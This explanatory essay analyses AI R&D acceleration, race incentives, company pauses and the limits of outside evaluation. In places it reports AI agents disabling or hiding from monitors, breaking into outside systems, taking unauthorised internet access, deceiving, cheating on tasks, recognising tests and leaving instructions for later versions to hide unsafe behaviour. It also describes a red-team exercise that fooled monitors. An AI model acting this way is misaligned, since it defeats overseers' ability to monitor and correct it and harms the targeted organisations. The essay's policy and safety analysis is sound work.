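METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It had access to scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, about 15 interviews with key staff, and data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic could also redact anything from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly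 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts access and free use of models from the companies.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

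METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index might exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Members of METR's team disagreed about some of this.

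Other measures give much larger numbers, but they answer different questions. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considers very weak evidence. In a note from July, METR (2026) started instead from Anthropic's contributors producing eight times as much code as before. In the note's simplest model:

overall productivity gain = 8^(share of the work that is coding)

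If coding were half of a researcher's work, the gain would be the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If it were 30%, the gain would be about 1.9. Both figures measure only one researcher's productivity, and a company's progress also depends on chips, on experiments that take time to run, and on choosing the right experiments.

Anthropic's published position was that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace, the warning threshold it had judged in April that Mythos Preview did not meet. It later reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

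The two findings conflict less than they seem to. METR's figure of 1.9 includes acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is short of a doubling. Across METR's confidence interval, however, the same calculation gives a range of about 1.4 to 2.4, so a doubling cannot be ruled out. The findings also cover different periods, and one year of data is too little to show whether the faster pace will last.

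It remains in dispute whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it appears to have, based on the study and the wording of Anthropic's policy, thezvi reports. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a company analysis that would address the policy. METR has reason to want more than the company's word, because in May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small survey and overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation.

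None of this shows that people have lost control of the research. Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assists its researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times. thezvi's extrapolation, which he calls naive, suggests that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, but it extends a short and uncertain trend a long way.

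The evidence about supervision is more worrying than the evidence about speed. According to the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in the same month METR and Redwood Research described a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI also warns that safety work may not keep pace and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

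A waiting period addresses speed by giving people more time, but it does not fix a monitor that an agent can switch off. Having outside testers regularly attack the monitors would address that problem, and a company could be required to include the results in a safety case before it gives a new model wider access.

### The gap between internal and released models

Anyone who judged Anthropic's progress only by its public models would have missed much of the acceleration. thezvi accepts that the public record could be read as a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included.

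METR's study refers to three unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. When METR published its study in November, Model 2 had gone unreleased for more than three months after training. This is longer than the six weeks between the start of Mythos Preview's internal use and its announcement, although Model 2's period is counted from the end of training rather than the start of internal use.

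Faster research also makes a delay of the same length before release matter more. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, three months of unreleased work produces progress that used to take nearly six. Companies can also run many more copies of a model than an ordinary customer can afford, so benchmark scores may understate how much more they can do with AI.

A company may hold a model back because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or because it is a prototype that nobody would want to buy, so a gap between internal and public models is not always a sign of recklessness. But a regulator that relies on public models will underestimate both what a company can build and how quickly its abilities are growing. A law could correct this by requiring companies to give officials confidential test results for their most capable internal model, whether or not they plan to release it.

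## Whether restraint survives competition between companies and between countries

A company that delays a model for safety bears most of the losses, while much of the benefit goes to others. If a rival carries on, the cautious company may also lose customers, staff and influence, and the dangerous model arrives anyway. Even so, several companies paused training or held models back in 2026. Long before frontier models existed, theorists had asked whether such restraint could last.

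### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety

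The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that team's level of safety is also the probability that the AI works as intended. A failure is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly improves its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it does win. The model looks for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth safety × e. The cost is ε times the team's chance of winning, which is 1 divided by the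 number of teams. The gain and the cost balance when

safety = µ ÷ (e × number of teams)

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1, which means the largest possible capability gap between teams equals what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

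| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity generally make disaster more likely in this model, although extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum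 of 1.

This may be less of a problem for requiring companies to report more than it looks, because the teams in the model learn about one another's capabilities, whereas much of the information that reporting laws require concerns safeguards. Companies could also send test results to a regulator in confidence, so that rivals learn nothing from them.

The percentages are not a guide to the real odds, because the model assumes a single finish line and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, and leaves out governments, customers and second chances. It also assumes that only the winner's finished AI can cause a disaster, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an evaluation, and the race continued afterwards. The model is more useful for showing that a company can be cautious when it has a comfortable lead but is tempted to give up that caution when a rival is close behind.

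### When waiting is the better choice

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) bring customers, courts and regulators back into the analysis. They also allow for a race that never ends, in which companies compete to stay ahead. Drug companies gain from speed too, but they generally don't keep cutting safety to outpace each other. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Those forces are weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

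A company "cooperates", in their terms, if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Five things make this more likely:

- It is confident that the others will cooperate.
- It expects a large gain if everyone does.
- It would lose little by cooperating alone.
- It would gain little by exploiting the others' caution.
- It would suffer badly if nobody cooperated.

Suppose two companies have each finished a powerful model, and each must decide whether to wait for more safety work before using its model to build the next one.

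| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 14 |
| **A goes ahead** | A gets 14, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If A expects B to wait, A gets 10 by waiting and 14 by going ahead. If A expects B to go ahead, A gets 2 by waiting and 5 by going ahead. Going ahead is better in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both go ahead and each gets 5, when each could have had 10 if both had waited. Trust doesn't solve this, because A would go ahead even if it were certain that B would wait.

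Now suppose that the law imposes a penalty of 6 on any company that goes ahead, and that the penalty is certain to be applied. If its rival waits, a company now gets 8 from going ahead, less than the 10 from waiting. If its rival goes ahead, it gets −1 from going ahead too, less than the 2 from waiting. Both companies therefore wait and get 10, and neither incurs the penalty. A company can thus have a selfish reason to ask for a law that restricts it, as long as the law also restricts its rivals.

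The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If the authority catches an offender with probability p, the expected penalty is 6p. When its rival waits, a company does better by waiting too only if 14 − 6p is less than 10, so p must be above two-thirds. When its rival goes ahead, p only has to be above one-half. At 60%, then, one company would wait while the other went ahead. A heavier penalty can make up for weaker detection. If the penalty were 12, any probability above one-third would be enough.

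Existing penalties are small by this standard. Anthropic's sales reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty, in less than 12 minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days of sales, is large enough to matter to a company.

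A law can also have a large penalty that almost never applies, as in Anthropic's draft federal bill. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter techtrenches.dev, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A company could neglect many precautions without meeting that test.

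Besides penalties, reputation and repeated competition can encourage restraint. If customers and recruits shunned a company that went ahead alone, cutting its gain from 14 to 9, trust would start to matter. Each company would then do better to wait if it thought the other was more than 75% likely to wait. In repeated competition, a company that goes ahead while its rival waits gains an extra 4 in that round, but loses 5 in every later round if the rival never waits again. Waiting is then the better choice if the chance of each further round is above 4/9, or about 44%.

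Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a one-round game, because retaliation and regulation might come too late to matter. If so, voluntary restraint would weaken as automated research sped up. They also concede that their analysis is simplified, since real cooperation comes in degrees, and a company may break an agreement by accident or be unable to tell whether a rival has kept it.

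Askell and colleagues compare two older attempts at industry self-regulation: Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is closer to the chemical programme.

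### Promises that companies changed

Anthropic has twice loosened a commitment around the time it became inconvenient. In 2023 it promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, a scale of increasingly strict safeguards, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without fulfilling that promise. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy and that the current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. The current policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had also promised in 2023.

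Anthropic's second change, removing its pause pledge in February 2026, was more important. The new policy commits the company to delay only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. Some supporters of the change thought that the old pledge had perverse effects and that no voluntary policy could keep the risks low anyway. The new condition is close to what the race model predicts, because only a company that is ahead can give up some of its lead for safety. But Anthropic's chief executive puts the gap between American frontier companies at a few months, so the commitment is unlikely to produce a longer delay than that.

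By June Anthropic was asking for a joint slowdown. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited nuclear diplomacy as a precedent, since bitter rivals had still limited their weapons. An account published by Fudan University explains that the pause is conditional because a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world safer. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would therefore have to stop together, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. In the two-company example, this is an offer to move together from 5 to 10. The site techtrenches.dev objects that a company can make such a pledge without ever having to act on it, because somebody will always refuse.

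The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause might discourage rivals from skimping on safeguards, since they would gain less of an advantage by doing so. It could also let the least careful company gradually lower the standard for everyone.

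An older OpenAI commitment went in the opposite direction. According to Askell and colleagues, the company promised in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify. Eight years later, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing competing models within weeks of each other.

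Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score such promises more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which examined 16 companies that had made safety commitments to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model parameters, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure what companies had disclosed, so a company that had secured its models without disclosing it would still score badly. They show that outsiders couldn't confirm much of what the companies had promised, but they don't prove that the companies broke their word. The study also can't show how much of the shortfall came from competition rather than indifference.

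### The pauses and delays of 2026

The evidence on the other side is recent, and most of it comes from two companies.

| What the company held back | Duration | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to June | The model's ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models intended for deployment | Two weeks in the summer | Security after the Hugging Face attack |
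| Anthropic: training of some unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Its own models' break-ins |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days from September | An agent's unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in September | Deception, and acting without permission |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protecting parameters and improving alignment |

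These decisions set companies back. Amodei wrote in October that by holding Mythos back, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", techtrenches.dev reports. Mythos is probably the strongest case of restraint in the table, because Anthropic announced the model in April and everyone could see that most customers still couldn't buy it.

The summer pauses are weaker evidence that companies are willing to fall behind their rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal a pause, after OpenAI. Each company had just discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, so Anthropic's pause may not have been a response to OpenAI's. A company in that position has reasons to pause regardless of what its rivals do, including lawsuits, worried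 customers and the chance of another break-in.

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that the company hoped to use the same base model for later versions with further reinforcement learning, so it did not throw away the pretraining. GPT-6.2 Astra was in a published ranking of models by 18 November, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026), so dropping GPT-6.1 Astra set OpenAI back by about seven weeks at most.

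thezvi's suggestion that Anthropic hold back its own large models in return would have been the kind of reciprocity that Askell and colleagues describe. He wanted it to wait until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next upgrade or somebody else caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's new model may already have met thezvi's exception by then. Either way, any informal truce lasted no more than about six weeks.

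### The six-week delay and its critics

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining differs from the summer pauses because no accident forced it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had found no security incident or credible sign of one. Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work was unfinished in January. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

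Moving that many engineers is expensive, and harder to fake than a scheduled date. But better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company might have chosen some delay even if it didn't care about the public.

techtrenches.dev makes the most serious criticism, which is that nobody outside Anthropic could know whether the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, they will not see the day on which pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. An embedded evaluator might be able to check these things, but the company has not published any outside confirmation of the dates.

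Anthropic had also disclosed what is probably the same delay before Amodei's essay of 30 November. In its share prospectus, published on 26 October, it told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes this as a pause in training, but the filing's wording, as techtrenches.dev quotes it, better fits a late start.

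The earlier disclosure makes the November announcement look like publicity, since Anthropic was presenting an old decision as new evidence of its principles. But it also makes the decision more credible, because securities law, which here did some of the checking that AI law doesn't do yet, exposes a company that misleads investors in a prospectus to lawsuits and penalties. Even techtrenches.dev accepts for this reason that something really changed.

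The critic adds that Anthropic kept releasing products on time. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the shares began trading. Both models came from earlier training, so their release doesn't contradict the delay, but customers and competitors won't feel the delay's effects until 2027, when the postponed model would have been ready.

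### What the competitors did

Google's behaviour in the same weeks is rough evidence of whether one company's caution spreads to others. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful model, on 28 October, at first giving access only to some cyber defenders. It opened the model to developers, businesses and paying customers on 10 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」一般提供 導入価格は11月末まで、12月から2倍* (2026). Two more models, Hydrogen and Neon, followed on 12 and 18 November. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) presents all three among the month's achievements.

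Google had good reason to hurry. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* describes the company as having fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The race was still close after the new releases. Jagran Josh reports scores on one widely used index of 65 for Anthropic's best model, 62 for OpenAI's, 61 for Neon, and 60 for Carbon. According to both theories, small gaps like these are dangerous.

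The releases don't prove that Google ignored Anthropic's example. Anthropic announced its delay to the wider public only after all three models were out, and it postponed training, not sales. Nobody outside Google knows whether it also postponed a training run. The 13 days of restricted access to Carbon were also a brief form of caution. Google's record on voluntary disclosure is less encouraging. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May and that Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked.

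On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asking every frontier lab to make the same commitment. techtrenches.dev points out that the statement contains no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. The statement does show rivals that OpenAI sees a shared danger, which is one of the five conditions for cooperation. In the two-company example, though, both companies already know that 10 is better than 5, and they still go ahead.

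### Pressure from investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after its initial public offering raised a record $81 billion. The company had warned buyers in the prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports another warning, that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. Anthropic's lawyers evidently take seriously the risk that caution could put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how likely the losses are.

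Shareholders have less power over Anthropic than over most listed companies because, as CNA explains, its governance gives control to the founders. Investors who disliked a delay could sell their shares but could not vote the management out. There is no clear sign that they punished this delay, as the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it made headlines, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But a large index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy, so the price isn't good evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

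Anthropic's computing contracts may constrain it more than its shareholders do. According to CNA, it has agreed to buy computing worth up to $120.5 billion from SpaceX, about $110 billion from Amazon, and between $125 billion and $150 billion from Google. The total is roughly eight years of sales at the second-quarter rate. Anthropic must make many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity, while its income depends largely on how much customers use its models. Google and SpaceX also build competing models, so a long pause could leave Anthropic paying its rivals while they pulled ahead.

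A company can bear a six-week delay in pretraining because it can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. Withholding a flagship model for a year would be a much harder test, and no listed company with fixed commitments of this size has yet faced it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites a Wharton professor's concern that investors would be funding a race in which capability could outpace safety. Other AI companies will soon face the same pressure. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

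### The argument from China

A law can restrain every company in a country at once, so companies that comply don't fall behind domestic rivals, but they may still fall behind foreign ones. If American developers have to wait and Chinese developers don't, the United States could lose its lead. This risk is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause, since he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He nevertheless wants a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days.

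Whether these views are compatible depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, WPXI reports. A single 60-day wait would use up about a third of a six-month lead or a sixth of a 12-month one. A single 90-day wait would use up about half or a quarter, so neither wait would put China ahead.

But the wait would apply again with every major new model. The earlier calculation assumed that a generation takes 30 days to develop and that research goes half as fast without the newest model. Under those assumptions, a 90-day wait would slow American research by 37.5% and a 60-day wait by a third. If Chinese developers kept up the pace American research had before the slowdown, the American lead would disappear as follows.

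| | Six-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | 18 months | 36 months |
| 90-day wait | 16 months | 32 months |

These figures are probably too pessimistic. Developers who catch up partly by studying the leaders' released models would slow down when the leaders did, and Chinese companies may not be able to automate research as quickly. American companies could also keep selling a new model during the wait. But the lead is uncertain. Amodei's figure is one executive's estimate, and AI as Normal Technology says that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever companies in both countries have not released.

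The law could let an agency shorten the wait if the gap became too small. This would protect the lead but repeat the weakness of OpenAI's clause about its rivals, because each country could use the other's progress as a reason to relax its rules.

The United States could also lose its lead through theft, since a thief who copied an American model's parameters would wipe out months of advantage at once. If Anthropic's six weeks of security work prevent even one such theft, the delay will have protected more of the lead than it gave up. Competition with China is therefore a reason to avoid delays that achieve little, but also a reason to spend time on security before training.

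### Relocation and export controls

Askell and colleagues worried in 2019 that AI companies could easily move abroad, so strict national rules would only lead countries to compete by offering lax ones. They also cited research suggesting that competition between regulators can sometimes raise standards. Moving is harder now because a frontier developer depends on enormous data centres, long contracts with American suppliers and access to American customers, none of which it can take with it.

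Instead of moving its headquarters, a company could more easily have a foreign subsidiary carry out a sensitive training run or use a model awaiting release. A law would therefore need to cover affiliates and computing rented abroad. It could also make compliance a condition of market access, as the EU does. That condition gives a government little influence over a developer that intends to keep its model internal, so control over chips would matter more in those cases.

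Export controls are the main American method of slowing Chinese developers. Restricting sales of advanced chips makes large training runs abroad slower and more expensive, which can give American developers time to be more careful. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while it seeks a safety agreement with China. In the race model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so controls improve safety only if they lengthen the lead by a greater proportion than they increase enmity. If both grow by half, safety doesn't change. Nobody can measure enmity between governments precisely, but the formula is still useful for showing how damage to relations can cancel the safety benefit of a longer lead.

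A government could also offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits on training. The offer would give China a reason to cooperate, but relaxing the controls would shorten the government's own lead if China then broke the agreement.

### What the two governments could agree

Axios reported in September 2026 that, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither arrangement limits what anyone may train, but the channel, which Amodei welcomed, could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, and regular contact may build some trust.

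A limit would be harder to negotiate because the United States is ahead of China. If a waiting period applied only to models that advanced the world's frontier, American companies would bear nearly all of it at first, and the US government would object. The Chinese government would object if it applied to each country's best model, because both countries would slow down and China would remain behind. A shared threshold might suit both better, provided each government feared losing control of AI more than coming second.

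Clark's nuclear precedent is partly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. They agreed on a limit despite deep hostility, but it covered only what each side could check from a distance, and underground testing went on for decades.

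## Whether outsiders can see and measure what happens inside a lab

Laws on AI development face the same limit as the test ban, because a regulator can enforce a threshold or a waiting period only if it can tell whether a company is complying. Most of the evidence is on the company's computers. Several outside groups got access to some of it in 2026, and their experience gives a fair idea of what an inspector could establish.

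### What a compute total leaves out

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's ability depends mostly on how much computation went into training it. This was a reasonable approximation when pretraining used nearly all the computation. Companies can now also make a model more capable through reinforcement learning, synthetic data (text written by other models), and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs.

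Suppose a company trains a "teacher" with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company then uses the teacher to generate 2 trillion tokens of worked solutions in programming and mathematics. Generating a token, like any prediction, takes only two operations per parameter. Finally, the company trains a "student" with 30 billion parameters on those solutions and 8 trillion tokens of ordinary text.

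| What the regulator counts | Added computation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Writing the solutions | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Training the teacher | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) | 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP |

If only the student's own training counts, its compute is less than a fifth of the EU's threshold and less than 2% of the American one. It could still come close to the teacher on the kinds of problem that the solutions cover. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on a larger model's solutions, solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, against 79.8% for the larger model. A model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning without those solutions solved only 47%. A distilled student may still be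 much weaker than its teacher on other subjects.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation toward training compute, but that would bring the student's total only to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the teacher's training compute would cover the student, but also a hobbyist's model trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers. As a compromise, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training the student would cost about $2.5 million. Writing the solutions would bring the total to $5.3 million, so the student would be covered only if that expense counted.

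Charnock and colleagues note that a model given more computing power while it works can be far more capable than its training compute suggests. They propose disclosures about internal computing and related models, which would help outsiders account for this and trace behaviour inherited from earlier models.

The best remedy is probably a record of which models each model learned from and how much computation each step used. A law could then cover any model that learned from a regulated model and scored close to it on tests of dangerous abilities. Inspectors would have to check the record against the company's training logs, because they can't reliably tell from a finished model how its developer made it.

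### Testing something that keeps changing

A company has commercial reasons to keep a released model stable, since customers build products on it. Kwon and Casper point out that these reasons don't apply to internal models. Internal models may also call on other models and change code that those models depend on, so testing one model can miss what several do together.

Outside reviews are slow by comparison. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are dated 20 October and 5 November in its list of updates, and Anthropic finished training at least one more model in between. METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring described the system as it stood on or before 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding the system during the review, and the public summary did not appear until 22 October.

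A company can give evaluators a hash of the model they test, a short code that changes if any of the model's parameters change. The evaluators can later compare it with the hash of the model that staff are using to check whether the two are the same version. But even a trivial adjustment produces a new hash, so a law would still need a rule for when to test again.

Evaluators can also study a whole training run. METR's next assessment at OpenAI will cover the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to thezvi, METR will be able to sample saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks, and the monitoring records. This should show when an unwanted behaviour first appeared, which a test of the finished model could not. For routine supervision, a company could run a short set of automatic tests on every saved version and call in outside evaluators when the scores changed.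 These tests would detect gains in known abilities but would probably miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In about 13% of the automated scenarios Anthropic used to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, the model showed signs of noticing that the situation was artificial, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*. Anthropic concluded that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

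Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. Then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model recognises 13% of the tests, evaluators measure a rate of 1.74%, close to the true 2%. If it recognises 95%, they measure 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate. The Sonnet 4.5 figure counts only visible signs of recognition, so the share of tests it recognised could be higher. The figure also describes a model that is now a year old, and later models may be better at spotting tests.

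The same uncertainty affects attempts to improve models' behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have distorted the results, so some of the drop may have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

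Measurements of a model's ability also have problems, because the results depend on how evaluators score and set up the tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the answer depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated cheating. The model looks more capable if tasks it completed by cheating count as successes rather than failures. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations questioned a model as a chatbot user would. An agent that works with tools may do much better with good supporting software, so an evaluator who lacks that software may underestimate it.

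Passing every test doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without misbehaving, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company whose agents perform a million tasks a week would have about 1,000 failures a week.

The most useful remedy is to examine the model's real work and written reasoning as well as tests. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026 playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR (2026) concludes in its June progress report that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring.

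That conclusion depends on models continuing to reason in text that people can read and trust. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A law could require companies to keep the original reasoning and show it to evaluators, but this would not guarantee that the reasoning was honest.

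### What evaluators were promised and what they received

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed evaluators' "editorial independence". But both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said that this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

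Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October. A week later it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

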